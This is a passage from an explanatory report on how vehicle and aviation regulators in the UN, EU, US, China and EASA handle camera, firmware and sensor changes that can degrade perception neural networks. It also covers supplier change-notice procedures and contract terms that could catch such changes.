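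If manufacturers don't store the RXSWIN in the car, UNECE requires them to declare the software versions to the authority and make them readable through a standard interface, such as the diagnostic port. They must currently update this declaration whenever a version changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* reports a proposal to drop that requirement because other amendments would have manufacturers declare the versions under each regulation.

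The records also include a checksum, a short code calculated from the software file. If the file has changed or become corrupted, its code no longer matches the recorded one. A match confirms that the car has the intended firmware, but not that the firmware produces images that suit the network.

The safeguard against failed updates has a similar limit. If an installation fails or stops partway, the car must be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state. Firmware that installs correctly but makes pedestrians harder to detect would trigger neither response.

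Most cars on sale have driver assistance rather than automated lane keeping, so the driver remains responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to many of these systems and has its own sections on software identification and modifications. Drivers may compensate for some errors after a bad update, but this can hide the problem from the manufacturer.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

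Regulation 157 covers one driving function, while the new Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems more generally, including vehicles without a driver. UNECE's vehicle forum approved Regulation 185 in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

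The forum also approved a matching global technical regulation for countries such as the United States that do not use type approval. Each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt it.

In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group describes the new rules as relying less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market.

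This approach could suit sensor changes better than a fixed track test. A safety case might include the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians reliably at night, supported by results from 50,000 recorded scenes. If all the recordings came from the old camera, they no longer fully support the claim once a new camera is fitted. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test or explain why the old results still apply. The quality of that explanation would depend on the engineers who write it and the authority that assesses it.

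In-service monitoring can help only if its measurements don't depend on the changed sensor. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has tested two warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, and the time left before a collision scored 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a car calculates this distance and time from its own camera and the camera no longer detects a motorcycle, the monitor may record a safe distance just before a crash. Comparing the camera's results with those of a radar or lidar would give a better warning.

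UNECE's experts are already working on a second phase. Three of the papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises from October 2026 bear on changes to sensors or models:

- The Netherlands proposed auditing how manufacturers manage AI, including data, testing and change control. Updated models would then not need fresh approval. A US predetermined change control plan for a medical device also avoids repeated submissions, but it lists the permitted changes in advance.
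- The UK discussed approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This could spare suppliers repeated assessments for each model of car, but they might withhold information from carmakers, and legal responsibility could become unclear. A supplier could then find itself in the same position as the maker of a medical AI that doesn't hear about a scanner update.
- Japan raised concerns about systems in which a single network handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident in such a system. Engineers would also find it harder to tell whether a new camera had affected detection or some later step.

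The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles cover vehicles that operate in a fixed area or on a fixed route, as well as automated parking. A parking system may rely on "perception sensors" installed in the car park. If the car park's operator replaced those sensors, the input to the driving system could change without any change to the car.

### The United States and California

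In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve designs before sale, so a carmaker can replace a camera or update its firmware without the agency's permission, as long as the vehicle still meets the standards.

Few of those standards concern images. One, for reversing cameras, specifies the area behind the car that the driver must be able to see and how soon the picture must appear. A retuned ISP could meet every requirement and still cause errors in a network that uses the same camera to detect children, because the standard deals with what a person sees on the screen.

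NHTSA's main power over sensor and firmware changes applies after they are in use. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it and recall the vehicles, even if they meet every standard. A firmware update that makes a car fail to detect pedestrians could be such a defect, but someone first has to notice the failures and trace them to the update.

The new global regulation could lead to more specific American rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft and on possible conflicts with US standards. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with planned chapters on testing, safety cases and monitoring after deployment. Comments are open until July 2027.

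California's Department of Motor Vehicles also requires permits for automated vehicles, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company applying for deployment has to describe the conditions in which its vehicles will operate and certify that it has tested them in those conditions. A new sensor matters under this system if it makes what the company told the department out of date, for example if the vehicles can no longer operate in fog.

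### Waymo's new sensors

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in California and elsewhere, has made one of the largest publicly documented sensor changes. In August 2024 it announced its sixth-generation driving system, which reduced the number of cameras from 29 to 13 and lidars from 5 to 4, while the number of radars stayed at 6. The remaining sensors may also have changed.

Waymo said the new system was on track to operate without a person at the wheel in about half the time earlier generations had needed. It credited experience from those generations, along with simulation and road testing. This suggests that Waymo could reuse much of what its networks had learned but still needed a long period of testing on the new hardware.

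The announcement doesn't compare detection accuracy on the old and new sensors, so outsiders can't tell how much performance initially fell after the swap or how much of it retraining recovered. Crash rates from the new vehicles will eventually provide some evidence, but Waymo also changed the vehicle and the software, so the sensors' effect will be hard to separate.

### China's rules on updates

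China regulates individual updates more closely than UNECE does. Under a notice that its industry ministry issued in 2022, manufacturers must register over-the-air updates before releasing them. The requirements then depend on what the update does:

| Update | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Doesn't change safety, energy, environmental or anti-theft performance | register it |
| Changes one of these | register it and submit evidence that the car still complies |
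| Concerns automated driving at Level 3 or above | obtain the ministry's approval |

A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. Its camera firmware would probably need approval if the manufacturer described it as part of the driving function. But the manufacturer might describe it as a minor improvement in picture quality and place it in the first group. As in Europe, the result depends on whether the manufacturer recognises that the camera's processing affects the network.

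China has since added a mandatory standard for software updates, which applies to new vehicle types from January 2026. On 30 July 2026, it also published a standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, which according to GlobalAutoRegs applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told a UNECE meeting in January 2026 that the country's rules built on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

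### Minor and major changes to aircraft

Part 21 of Europe's aviation rules classifies changes to an approved aircraft design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on mass, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A company with the right authorisation can classify changes and approve minor ones itself, while major changes usually need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

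If a camera that helps an aircraft find the runway only sends pictures to a cockpit screen, replacing it with one of the same weight, power supply and resolution might count as a minor change. If a neural network uses the pictures to calculate the aircraft's position, the same replacement could affect how accurately the aircraft lands. The company making the change would have to examine the network's performance before it could justify calling the change minor.

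Under EASA's guidance on classifying software changes, changes to the code of the most safety-critical software normally count as major unless they only vary a parameter within a range that the company has already verified. An engineer might therefore treat a new sharpening setting as minor because it lies within the camera's tested range, even if the tests checked only that the camera worked and not whether the network performs equally well across that range.

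EASA's separate guidance on machine learning, most recently issued in 2024, comes closer to addressing input shift. It requires a developer to define the operating conditions for the machine-learning component, including the range of each relevant parameter, and then collect data that represent those conditions. The parameters can describe the sensor as well as weather, altitude and time of day.

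Whether an engineer following the guidance would notice the effect of a new camera depends on which parameters are on that list. If it contains only daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres and an altitude below 1,000 metres, the aircraft appears to be operating within its approved conditions, because a replacement camera changes none of these. If the list also includes bit depth, noise and exposure range, the engineer can see that the new camera falls outside it and that the training data no longer represent the input.

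The guidance also calls for monitoring whether inputs stay within the expected range and distribution while the system operates. Monitoring the distribution is important because a new tone curve can shift most pixel values while keeping them all between 0 and 255, so a range check alone would miss the change. Of the vehicle and aviation texts discussed here, this guidance most directly addresses a change in image statistics.

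The guidance is not binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning it into formal specifications that keep its emphasis on defined operating conditions and representative data. For now, a developer and EASA would have to agree on the requirements for each project.

### When a supplier changes the part

All these procedures rely on the manufacturer knowing about the change. Carmakers rarely make their own image sensors, so they depend on suppliers to notify them.

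Many carmakers use the Production Part Approval Process, an industry procedure in which a supplier submits samples, measurements and test results before it begins regular deliveries. The supplier must tell the customer before it changes the part's design, material, manufacturing process or factory. The customer then decides whether to require new samples and tests.

Under J-STD-046, the electronics industry's standard for product change notices, chip makers notify customers of major changes, meaning those that affect a part's form, fit, function or reliability. They normally give at least 90 days' notice before shipping the changed part. If a customer doesn't acknowledge the notice within 30 days, the supplier can assume the customer accepts the change.

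A change can meet the electrical specification and still affect a neural network. For example, a data sheet might allow up to 6 electrons of noise per reading. The old sensors averaged 2, and sensors from a new production line average 5. Both comply, but the new sensors produce noticeably grainier images in low light.

In this example the customer would probably receive a notice, because the production line had changed. A new dye in the colour filters would probably also prompt a notice, because it is a change of material. The criteria work fairly well for listed physical changes, but less well when the supplier has to judge whether the part's function has changed. A supplier would consider a sensor's function unchanged if it still delivers 12-bit images at 30 frames per second.

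Even a prompt notice may not include what the perception team needs, which is a description of how the new sensor's images differ from the old version's. It typically describes the change and reports reliability tests, such as how the chip withstands heat and repeated temperature changes, but these tests only show whether the sensor will keep working. The chip maker usually can't test how the change affects the carmaker's perception network, because it has no access to it.

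The notice also has to reach the engineers who train the network. A sensor maker may send it to the company that builds the camera module, which decides whether to inform the carmaker. The carmaker's purchasing department may then approve the part without telling those engineers. If the module maker takes 45 days to pass on a 90-day notice, the carmaker has only 45 days left to record new images and test the network on them.

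A carmaker can write stricter terms into its contracts. The camera measurement standard EMVA 1288 provides methods for measuring gain, noise and the number of electrons at which a pixel saturates. The contract could limit how far each may differ from the approved part, rather than setting only a maximum. For the sensor above, requiring noise to stay within 1 electron of the original 2 would have ruled out the new average of 5. The contract could also require the supplier to give notice of any change to the module's firmware or ISP settings, and to send sample units early enough for the carmaker to photograph the same scenes with both versions and run its network on the images.
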